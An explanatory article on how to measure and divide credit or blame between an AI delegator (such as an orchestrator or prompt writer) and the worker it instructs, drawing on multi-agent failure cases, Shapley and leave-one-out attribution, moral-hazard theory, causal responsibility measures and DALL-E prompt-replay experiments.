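# Measuring and attributing capability when another agent sets a worker's prompt and context

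## Delegators, workers and the result they share

Delegation occurs when one agent, the delegator, hands a task to another, the worker. With artificial intelligence (AI), the delegator may be a person typing a request to a chatbot, a program splitting a job among copies of a language model, or software assigning trips to human drivers. The delegator chooses the instructions and information, and the worker uses them to carry out the task. The result depends on both agents, and a single measurement of it does not show how much each contributed. This matters to a company choosing whether to spend money on a better model or on better instructions, and to a court deciding who pays for a mistake.

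*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) records a small example in which a request asked for the release years of several titles, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the orchestrator, an AI delegator that splits a task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their answers. Its training data ended before the novel came out, and it could not search the web. It prompted a worker, a second copy of GPT-5 that could search, to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The worker returned 2015, which is correct for the song, but the final answer about the novel was wrong.

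Neither the worker nor the orchestrator was well placed to notice the mistake. The worker saw only the orchestrator's instruction and not the rest of the list, where the other titles were also books and might have revealed the mistake. The orchestrator received the final answer but not the searches behind it.

The zero a grader gives this item could result from a wrong instruction, a missing fact such as the author's name, or a poor search by the worker. Here the messages suggest that the instruction was at fault. They are less conclusive in another case from the same work, which involves *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5 asked its worker for a film of that title. The worker came across the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted the guess. Both agents erred. Dividing the error between them would require further runs to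 test whether this worker succeeds with a better instruction and whether a better worker succeeds despite the bad one.

The trouble may start even earlier, with the original request, which seems never to have stated that the titles were books. As Stojanovska and colleagues quote it, the request asks for the release year "for each of the following" and then lists titles, and they count the word "book" in a worker's prompt as an addition.

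Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes engineers who run a large test of a coding agent, see the overall score move by a few percentage points and "have no idea why it changed".

### Inside an agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text. The prompt is the set of instructions a worker receives for a task. The context is everything the worker can read when it acts: the prompt, files, earlier messages and tool results. The worker can use only information that is in its context or that the model learned in training. The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and determines when to stop.

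Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a typical arrangement in which a worker starts with none of the orchestrator's conversation, unless it is a "fork", which copies all of it. The orchestrator passes the worker a single text prompt and gets back only its final message. The worker's context may also include a developer's standing instructions and material added by the harness, so the orchestrator can be one of several writers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together.

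*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant system, explains that isolating workers keeps the orchestrator's context short because their intermediate steps never enter it. However, anything the orchestrator leaves out of its instructions, or a worker leaves out of its report, does not reach the other agent.

Two runs can also differ when their prompts are identical. A model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, and in a long task an early difference can change how the rest of the work goes. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If two prompts each work half the time and each is tried once, one will succeed and the other fail in half of such comparisons, and an observer could wrongly credit the difference to the wording.

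### What the delegator chooses and what the worker decides

In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator delegates by filling in a form with four fields: instruction, context, model and tools. Only the instruction and model are required, so an orchestrator can delegate a task without giving the worker any context. The delegator also makes choices before and after filling in the form.

- How to split the task. In a coding run that *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes, the orchestrator had to rebuild an existing program. It set 17 workers to investigate the program, kept the building for itself, and was still planning when the run ended.
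- Which worker gets each part. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents turn mathematics into proofs that a computer can check, the orchestrator picks a stronger or weaker model for each task.
- The wording. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recalls the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.
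- The information to include or leave out. The proof-writing orchestrator can attach a list of statements already known to be false, or a memo from an earlier worker. Without the memo, the next worker has to repeat the search.
- The tools. A worker with web search and no access to a company's internal messages cannot find a fact that exists only in those messages, however well it searches.
- The checks: what counts as success, whether to look in on the work, whether to retry a part that failed.
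- The use of the answer. An orchestrator can accept it, summarise it, ask again or overrule it. Stojanovska and colleagues quote one that received the correct publication year of a novel and reasoned that the worker was wrong.

The worker decides how to interpret the instruction, which steps to take, which sources to believe, when it has done enough and what to report. It has little to do beyond execution when the request is detailed, but must split the task again when given only a broad objective.

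A worker can also ask for missing information or object to the request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises delegators to state in every prompt when the worker should stop and report uncertainty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that AI workers may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. The paper also describes the opposite fault, drawn from studies of aviation and medicine, in which a more experienced delegator assumes that the worker knows more than it does and asks for too little. Workers also need a way to ask questions. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent could not steer its workers while they ran. If the harness gives a worker no way to ask questions, the fact that it asked none is poor evidence about the worker.

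### Capability, contribution and responsibility

People who argue over whether "the model did it" or "the prompt did it" often have different questions in mind.

Some people ask about capability, meaning what the worker can do with the best instructions and context available. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Saying that a system has a capability in this sense is a claim about many possible runs, most of which nobody will carry out.

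Contribution is how much of a particular past result came from each side. Measuring it requires a reference state, meaning the alternative with which the actual delegator or worker is compared. The orchestrator's prompt about the song probably did harm compared with a prompt that gave only the title. It did almost no harm compared with not delegating at all, since the orchestrator could not search and knew nothing of a novel that came out after its training. Part of the result may also belong to neither side alone but depend on the particular pairing, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a less literal worker might have mentioned that a novel of the same name had just appeared, and the faulty prompt would then have done less damage.

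Responsibility means having to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues treat the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation itself, so responsibility depends on roles and agreements as well as on causes. An employer may have to pay for an employee's error even if the employer did nothing to contribute to it. In the case of the novel, the worker was evidently capable of looking up a date, and the orchestrator's wording contributed most to the error. Responsibility would lie outside both programs, perhaps with the company that built the system or with the person who relied on the answer without checking. Responsibility is harder to assign in longer chains. Tomašev and colleagues fear that when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, each will act as an "unthinking router" and pass a misunderstanding on.

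### Why a poor result sets only a lower bound

Write *s(p, c)* for the share of runs in which a worker succeeds with prompt *p* and context *c*. Its capability *C* at the task is the highest value that *s* reaches over all the prompts and contexts that count as fair help:

*C* = max *s(p, c)*

A test tries one pair of prompt and context, or a few. The success rate under any one pair cannot lie above the maximum. If a worker succeeds 20% of the time with a given prompt, its capability is at least 20%, and the test leaves open how much higher it goes. (The bound applies to the true rate. A handful of lucky runs can overstate that.)

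Psychologists similarly distinguish performance, which is what someone does on an occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) write in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a failure can come from a "missing enabler", something the worker relies on and does not receive, or from a limit on how much processing it can do, as when a student cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. With an AI worker, the delegator often controls both. The task itself can also be at fault. Anthropic describes tasks in a coding test that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, although the grader looked in one particular place. It advises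 that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

Evaluators respond with elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as asking the model to break the task down, giving it a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise one another. AISI is concerned that weak elicitation would lead it to underestimate a dangerous model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that further improvement is always possible, so it ties the effort to what a motivated bad actor would plausibly put in. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited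 the model is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Some failures should count against a worker. Millière and Rathkopf object to the assumption that failure always reveals a missing ability, which is consistent with failure sometimes revealing one. If skilled people try many prompts, look for the cause and still see the worker fail, that is good evidence of a limit in the worker, though not proof.

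The word "fair" is important in the definition because the best prompt for any question is one that contains the answer, so without it every worker would count as able to do everything. Suppose a delegator finds a bug in a program and tells a coding worker which line it is on. A correct repair shows that the worker can write the repair, but is no evidence that it could have found the bug.

Researchers can disagree about where help ends and doing the work begins. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that test reasoning by analogy. Models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also required counting, which models do badly without a tool that runs code. Whether such a tool is fair help depends on whether counting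 is part of the ability being measured, which no experiment can decide.

An evaluator can at least vary the help on purpose. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, proposes measuring a step under three conditions: with no help on the earlier steps it depends on, with correct results for those steps, and with false ones. For the novel, the worker would receive the title alone, the title with its author, or the title with a false statement that it is a film. The gain from adding the author measures the value of that hint, and the loss from the false statement measures how much a bad delegator can reduce this worker's performance.

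### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of work, which differ in what they hold fixed. Theorists propose rules for dividing a joint result. Some experimenters keep the model the same and vary the people who instruct it, while others have one AI instruct another and replace one of the two. Benchmark operators rerun a model with different software around it. To find the source of a failure in a multi-agent system, researchers alter one agent's step and see whether the outcome changes. Companies report on agents doing real work, usually without holding anything fixed. Psychologists study whom people credit and blame, and legal scholars study whom the law holds answerable, but this work on responsibility doesn't measure who contributed what.

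## How theory divides a joint result

The geneticist Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact, nobody can assign separate quantities to them for a single event. He used the example of two people building a wall. Counting bricks gives each person's share if both lay bricks, but not if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, but the argument also applies to a prompt and a worker, since neither produces anything without the other.

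Researchers can still divide the difference between two results. They compare the success rate of one pairing of prompt and worker with that of another and work out how much of the gap came from changing each side. Several rules exist for this, and they disagree. An invented example is enough to show why. Suppose a company gives the same kind of task to a weak and a strong worker, each with a poor and a good prompt, and these are the true success rates:

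| | Poor prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak worker | 20% | 50% |
| Strong worker | 40% | 90% |

The best pairing beats the worst by 70 percentage points.

### Average, effects and interaction

Statisticians would write each score in such a table as a sum:

score = average + delegator effect + worker effect + interaction + noise

The average over the four pairings is 50%. The prompt represents the delegator's side here. The good prompt averages 70% across the two workers, so the prompt effects are +20 and −20 points. The strong worker averages 65% across the two prompts, so the worker effects are +15 and −15 points. For the best pairing, these effects predict 50 + 20 + 15 = 85%, but the actual rate is 90%. The 5-point difference is the interaction. Noise is the difference between this true rate and the rate observed in a limited number of runs.

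The interaction appears as only five points because the model spreads it over all four cells. The good prompt adds 30 points for the weak worker and 50 for the strong one, so the total interaction is 20 points.

The sum balances for any four numbers, as Lewontin stressed about his own version of it, so it describes results without explaining them. Whether anyone can fill in the terms depends on which pairings they ran. A company that replaced its model and rewrote its prompts in the same week would see its result rise from 20% to 90%, but couldn't divide the 70 points between the two changes. A company that tried both workers with only the poor prompt would correctly find the strong worker 20 points better with that prompt, but would miss that the difference is 40 points with the good one. Studies of many people who all use one AI system have the same problem, because they vary the person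 but not the AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers with a single AI partner to study cannot identify the part of a result that belongs to a particular pairing.

A crossed design solves this by pairing each of several delegators or prompts with each of several workers, provided that each pairing runs more than once. In *Analysis of variance*, Gelman (2006) describes a flight-simulator experiment with 5 treatments, 8 airports and one measurement for each of the 40 combinations. The analysis separates the effect of the treatments from that of the airports, but the remaining variation, about a quarter of the total, could be interaction or noise. With three measurements per combination, the analyst could have estimated interaction and noise separately.

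Estimating an interaction takes more runs than people tend to expect. In the invented example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the 20-point interaction is about 27 points with ten independent runs of each pairing, and about 9 points with a hundred.

Records from ordinary use are a poor substitute for a crossed design because skilled delegators may also pick better models. Gelman explains that when some pairings are more common than others, how much variation each factor appears to account for depends on the order in which the analyst enters the factors.

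### Four ways to divide 70 points

Upgrading the worker first raises success from 20% to 40%, and the better prompt then raises it to 90%, so the worker contributes 20 points and the prompt 50. Upgrading the prompt first raises success from 20% to 50%, and the better worker then raises it to 90%, so the prompt contributes 30 points and the worker 40. Which upgrade appears to matter more depends on the order, even though both calculations use the same table.

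The disagreement comes from the interaction between the two upgrades. Alone, the better worker adds 20 points and the better prompt adds 30, which makes 50. The other 20 points appear only when both upgrades are in place, so whichever upgrade is added second gets credit for them.

This matters for replay, which means running prompts written for one model on another. A researcher might run the old prompts on the new model and then the new prompts on the new model, without trying the new prompts on the old one. That gives three of the four numbers, 20, 40 and 90, and only one way to divide the gain. The researcher could not tell from those data that changing the prompts before the model gives a different division.

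The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a component's contribution over every order of adding the components. The worker gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the prompt (50 + 30)/2 = 40. For *n* components the formula is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every set of the other components, |*S*| is the number of components in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the result when only the components in *S* are in place. With two components both weights are one half.

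Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It shares out the whole gain, treats interchangeable components alike, and gives nothing to a component that never changes the result. When two scores are added together, it also gives each component the sum of its shares in the two. The equal-treatment condition splits the interaction in half. Neither upgrade can produce those 20 points without the other, so each gets 10. Someone who thinks that writing the prompt took all the ingenuity may find this split unfair, and measurement can't settle whether it is.

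Leave-one-out is simpler. It removes or replaces one component of the complete system and measures how much the score drops. Going back to the weak worker lowers the score by 40 points (90 to 50), and going back to the poor prompt lowers it by 50 (90 to 40).

| Rule | Worker | Prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the worker first | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Upgrade the prompt first | 40 | 30 | 70 |
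| Shapley value | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Leave-one-out from the best pairing | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The leave-one-out figures add up to 90 because the loss of either upgrade also destroys the interaction, so the 20 points count twice.

These figures suit different decisions. Leave-one-out suits a company that has both upgrades and may have to give one up. A company that has neither and can afford only one can compare the gains from the bottom of the table, 20 for the worker and 30 for the prompt. The Shapley figures don't correspond to any single purchase, but they are useful to someone who has to divide a fixed bonus.

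Leave-one-out misleads when components duplicate each other. If two workers would each have found the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. The Shapley value takes more computation, since a system of ten agents has 1,024 possible combinations and leave-one-out needs only 11 runs. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both rules on working systems and treats them as special cases of one formula that differ only in the weight they give to each combination.

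### The reference state

The analyst has to specify the score, the weights and the reference state in that formula. Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent has importance only relative to these choices.

In the invented example, the poor prompt is the reference state for the good one. Suppose the company finds a middling prompt with which the strong worker succeeds 80% of the time. Measured against that prompt, the good prompt adds 10 points instead of 50, even though its wording hasn't changed.

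The most drastic reference state is absence. With no worker or no prompt, success is zero, so leave-one-out gives the strong worker and the good prompt 90 points each. It gives the strong worker and the poor prompt 40 points each. The two sides always receive equal credit, however good or bad they are, because this comparison shows only that the system needs both.

The same thing happens when researchers delete an orchestrator. The workers receive no subtasks, so the system cannot run, and a common workaround is to score it as zero. Lu and colleagues warn that this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Deleting a poor orchestrator stops the system just as deleting a good one does, so the resulting score doesn't measure skill. To measure skill, the researcher has to keep the role and change what fills it, for example by substituting a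 different model with the same prompt and tools. The result then depends on the substitute chosen. A researcher can also keep the model and improve its prompt, which measures how much better the orchestrator could have been with different instructions.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. In percentage points, the two upgrades reinforce each other. In ratios, their combined effect is slightly less than the product of their separate effects. The strong worker doubles the weak worker's success rate under the poor prompt, and the good prompt multiplies the weak worker's rate by 2.5. Multiplying these effects gives an expected rate of 100%, but the actual rate is 90%. Epidemiologists face the same choice of scale when two exposures cause disease. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that joint effects may be sums or products and that it is often difficult to establish which.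 Anyone who claims that a delegator and a worker "amplify" each other should therefore give the scale.

### Shares of variation and shares of information

Many studies report what percentage of the variation in results a factor accounts for, but that percentage depends on how common each prompt and each worker is. If all four pairings in the table are equally common, the prompt accounts for about 62% of the variance in success rates, the worker for 35% and the interaction for 4%. If nine tasks in ten get the good prompt and the success rates in the table stay the same, the worker's share rises to 70% and the prompt's falls to 28%.

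Lewontin's main complaint about studies that divided human traits between genes and environment was that their percentages described one population at one time. *Diversity and its causes* discusses which mix an analyst should use instead: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history happened to produce. No choice is obviously right. A study of prompts by expert engineers and one of prompts by the public could report very different shares for the same two models, and both could be correct.

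Lewontin also rejected the idea that a factor's share is the amount of variation that would disappear if the factor were the same for everyone. Suppose one task in ten gets the good prompt, and the company then uses that prompt for every task. This removes a source of variation, but the variance in success rates rises by almost half because the two workers differ more with the good prompt than with the poor one. Northcott later extended the criticism and argued that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of a cause.

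Riedl and Rosas instead divide the information that the two sides provide about the outcome. Some comes from only one side, some is redundant because either side supplies it, and some is synergistic, available only from both together. They propose calling a team's behaviour emergent only if the synergistic part is above zero. They also criticise the usual comparison of people working alone with people using AI, because it cannot distinguish a gain that simply adds the AI's ability to the person's from one that depends on their combination.

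In the invented example, with all pairings equally common, the prompt and the worker together supply 0.21 bits of information about whether a task succeeds (one bit settles a fifty-fifty question). The prompt alone supplies 0.12 bits and the worker alone 0.07. Three measurements are not enough to determine four unknown parts, so the analyst has to add a rule. One rule that Riedl and Rosas use sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that the prompt and the worker each supply alone. The result is 0.07 bits of redundancy, 0.05 that only the prompt supplies, none that only the worker supplies, and 0.09 of synergy.

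The worker did contribute, since the strong worker does better with either prompt. The worker's zero comes from the rule. Riedl and Rosas accept that this rule may not suit every setting and that the requirements behind some of the alternatives contradict one another. Synergy is also the largest part, although the interaction was only 4% of the variance. The method is much more useful for showing that a joint effect exists than for deciding how much credit each side deserves.

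### Paying a team when only the total is visible

All these calculations assume that someone can rerun the work with other pairings. Often the team does the job once and nobody sees anything but the joint output. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined what this does to incentives. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions:

- There are at least two members. Each chooses how much effort to make, and the others cannot observe it.
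- Output rises with each member's effort, smoothly and without increasing returns.
- Each member cares only about pay minus the cost of effort, and that cost grows at a steady or rising rate.
- Pay depends on total output alone, and the members' pay always adds up to exactly that output.
- The best combination of efforts, meaning the one that maximises output minus everyone's costs, requires some effort from each member and leaves a surplus.

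Under these conditions no sharing rule makes the best combination of efforts stable. At least one member will always gain by doing less.

An example with two partners illustrates this. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and an effort of *a* costs the partner who makes it *a*²/20. The best plan is for each to make an effort of 10, which produces 20 at a total cost of 10. But if they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort adds, so each stops at 5. Output minus cost then falls from 10 to 7.5.

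No way of splitting the output can keep both partners from slacking. To deter a partner, the split must cut that partner's pay by as much as the slacking reduces output. Since nobody knows who slacked, both partners' pay must fall by that amount. A shortfall of 1 would then cut total pay by 2, but total pay must equal output, which has fallen by only 1.

The solution is to stop paying the partners the entire output. Suppose each partner receives 6 if output reaches 20 and nothing if it doesn't. If one makes an effort of 10, the other does best to do the same, since the bonus of 6 exceeds the cost of 5. It is also stable for both to do nothing. When output reaches 20, the remaining 8 goes to someone outside the team. Holmstrom saw this as a role for an owner, and as a reason why firms with owners may have an advantage over partnerships.

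Later work changed the assumptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work if members dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a poor outcome, can then sometimes succeed even though it pays out the whole output. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, lets output have several measurable dimensions. Efficient sharing is then generally possible when the number of dimensions exceeds the total number of things the members choose divided by one less than the number of members. A delegator and a worker who each choose one thing would need an output with at least three dimensions.

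The theorem assumes that nobody observes individual contributions and derives a consequence for pay, so it does not prove that contributions cannot be measured. It does not depend on interactions between contributions, since the partners' output in the example is a plain sum. It would apply to a firm that writes prompts and a firm that supplies the model, if they shared a fee and could not check each other's work. It does not apply to a language model that receives no pay and for which effort is no burden.

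### Responsibility for a single failure

Someone investigating an accident usually has one failure to explain. Checking whether it would have happened without a particular act can identify a cause, except when other causes would have produced the failure anyway. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them caused the victory.

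The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change in the other circumstances (with further conditions to exclude spurious cases). They define its degree of responsibility as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote every winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

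If a delegator gives a worker the wrong account number for a payment, and the worker skips the check that would have caught it, either could have prevented the failure, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the delegator instead asks for the wrong year's accounts and the worker also adds them up incorrectly, either error alone would make the total wrong. The outcome depends on one error only after somebody has corrected the other, so *k* is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

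The other rules treat the two cases differently. (Here failure counts as 1 and success as 0, and the reference state is an agent that makes no error.)

| | Degree of responsibility | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party could have prevented the failure | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Each error was sufficient alone | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The degrees of responsibility in the first row add up to 2, and in the 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6. They need not add up to one, because each is worked out separately by asking what would have happened if one act had been different, and several acts can all be decisive for the same outcome. Only a rule such as Shapley's, which divides all of a fixed amount, guarantees a fixed total. A prompt can therefore be "100% responsible" for a failure while the worker is also 100% responsible.

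Success rates do not determine these degrees. Suppose the success rates of 20, 40, 50 and 90 percent came from the same 100 tasks, each pairing always gives the same outcome on a given task, and an upgrade never turns a success into a failure. The better worker alone fixes 20 of the failures, and the better prompt alone fixes 30. If these are 50 different tasks, another 20 need both upgrades. If the 20 are all among the 30, then 40 need both. The weak worker and the poor prompt each have degree 1 for a failure that either upgrade alone would fix, and 1/2 for a failure that needs both. To tell which kind a failure was, an investigator would have to rerun that task with the other pairings.

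When one cause takes effect before another can, the degree of responsibility depends on how the analyst describes the system, so people who describe it differently may assign different degrees. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause, and its degree is 1 or 1/2 depending on whether the analyst may consider a world in which Billy throws and misses. In a cruder model that records only who threw, both throws are causes with degree 1/2. The analogue in delegation is a wrong instruction that ends the task before the worker's own mistake can do any harm.

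Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before it acted, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. This distinction is important for a worker that sees only its prompt. The worker that looked up the song "The Night We Met" had no sign that the request was about a novel, so whatever its degree of responsibility for the wrong answer, its degree of blame was close to zero. A critic could argue that it should have checked for other works with that title. Chockler and Halpern let blame depend on what an agent should have known, as with a doctor who never read about a drug's side effects, but their formula cannot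 determine what the agent should have known. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a later review, also accounts for how normal or typical an event was, because this affects what people are willing to call a cause.

None of these numbers determines who was morally at fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same degree as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although the hundred may feel that they share the responsibility. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has responsibility 1 and, on reasonable assumptions about what he knew, blame 0. American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, can also differ from the measure. Under one of its standard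 principles, one wrongdoer's part in causing an injury does not reduce another's responsibility for it.

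## Experiments in which people instruct the AI

When people instruct the AI, researchers can change the prompt, the person or the model while keeping the rest the same. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) changed both the prompt and the model. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a target picture using a model that generates images from written descriptions. Each person received one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

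The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI setups: the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. Participants did not know which version they had. The researchers scored each image with CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures into lists of numbers, by calculating how similar the image's list was to the target's. Identical lists score 1. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers averaged each prompt's score over ten images.

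People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with almost the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description. The gain could therefore have come from the better generator, the longer prompts, or both.

### Replaying prompts on the other model

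Jahani and colleagues separated the two by replay:

1. They ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 2 again, in the same weeks as all the other runs, so that updates to the software could not distort the comparison. This is the starting score.
2. They ran those same prompts on DALL-E 3. Only the model changed, and the score rose by 0.0084.
3. They ran the prompts that other participants had written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 3. This time only the prompts changed, and the score rose by another 0.0079.

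The step from one model to the other makes up 51% of the total gain, and Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the better model. They also ran the remaining combination, the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2. The four scores, relative to the starting score, are:

| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

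The fourth number makes it possible to reverse the order. Changing the prompts first adds 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives the model about 70% and the prompts about 30%. The half-and-half split is therefore one of several defensible ways to divide the same gain.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The 0.0020 is indistinguishable from zero, and a standardised version of the comparison seems to put it slightly below zero. If so, the adapted prompts made the old model's results slightly worse, and the model's share in the reversed order is more than 100%. The 49% is also uncertain because it compares prompts written by different people. Its reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval for the prompt gain of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. With a different similarity score, designed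 to match human judgement better, the split was 54% to 45%. When the researchers standardised the scores within each picture and attempt, it was 43% to 56%. The interaction should be more reliable because it comes from running the same prompts on both models. Upgrading the model added 0.0144 to the scores of prompts written for DALL-E 3 and 0.0084 to the scores of the others.

Because chance alone decided who got which model, the whole 0.0164 is an effect of the model, including the 49% that came through what the model led people to write. Going by this experiment, a company that upgraded its model but kept its old library of prompts would have obtained about half of the available gain. If it had instead kept DALL-E 2 and copied the prompts of DALL-E 3 users, it would have gained almost nothing.

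The theory that accompanies the experiment fits these results less well than its authors suggest. They write the quality of an image as

*Q* = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the person's skill and *x* the effort put into the prompt, with each unit of effort costing *k*. The person picks the effort that maximises quality minus cost. Jahani and colleagues state that a better model then attracts more effort. In their formula, that is true only while *θs* is less than about 2.7 times *k*, so effort has to be expensive. When effort is cheap, which they assume elsewhere in the argument, a better model makes people try less hard because they are already close to a perfect image. The participants did the opposite and wrote more. The replay doesn't depend on this theory, since it only compares scores.

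DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are old models, and the shares describe one upgrade in 2023. The method is still useful, and anyone who has kept the old prompts and can still run the old model can repeat it. It requires tasks like this one, in which the generator retained nothing from earlier attempts. In a conversation, a person's second message responds to the model's first reply, so replaying that message on another model that had replied differently would produce an exchange that no one would have had.

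### When software rewrites the prompt

In the third group, GPT-4 acted as a second delegator, rewriting each person's prompt before it reached the image generator. People in this group scored only 0.0069 higher than people with DALL-E 2, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the better model (95% interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that nobody had asked for or slightly changed the meaning. OpenAI designed the rewriting to make images look better in general, which is little help to someone who needs an exact copy. The result is good evidence that rewriting designed for the wrong goal can erase much of the gain from a better model, but it does not show that automatic rewriting is bad when people have only a vague idea of what they want.

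The experiment compared heavier rewriting with lighter rewriting. OpenAI offered no way to switch the feature off, so Jahani and colleagues placed a hidden instruction before each prompt in the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, telling GPT-4 not to change the text. GPT-4 still changed 59% of those prompts, though less heavily. The "DALL-E 3" in the replay therefore includes some light editing by GPT-4 as well as the image generator. People in the third group were also reacting to images made from altered prompts, so they may have written different prompts than they otherwise would have. The researchers did not replay that group's prompts, so the 58% includes both the direct damage from rewriting and any damage to what people learned.

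### Leaders of human and AI teams

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, kept the kind of AI worker the same and looked at how much depended on the person in charge. A leader and three followers solve a puzzle, such as finding out why a machine is faulty. Each member holds some clues that the others lack, and nobody can solve it alone. The leader questions the followers and then submits an answer as a set of probabilities, for example 50% for option A and 50% for option E.

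Each of the 249 leaders led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents. Half of the leaders started with people and the other half with AI. The researchers repeatedly assigned leaders to human teams at random, so that a leader's success with all six teams could not be due only to good followers. They also predicted each team's score from its members' individual skills and looked for leaders whose teams consistently scored higher than predicted.

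Differences between leaders accounted for 57% of the variation in scores with AI followers (an R² of 0.57) and 50% with human followers. Both figures somewhat overstate the leaders' effect, because with only six scores per leader, fitting a separate average for each of 249 leaders would account for about 17% of the variation even if leaders made no difference. Weidmann and colleagues also estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises the team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 42% of the variance. That is still a large effect. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The estimate doesn't show how much the model matters, since every leader had the same kind of AI followers.

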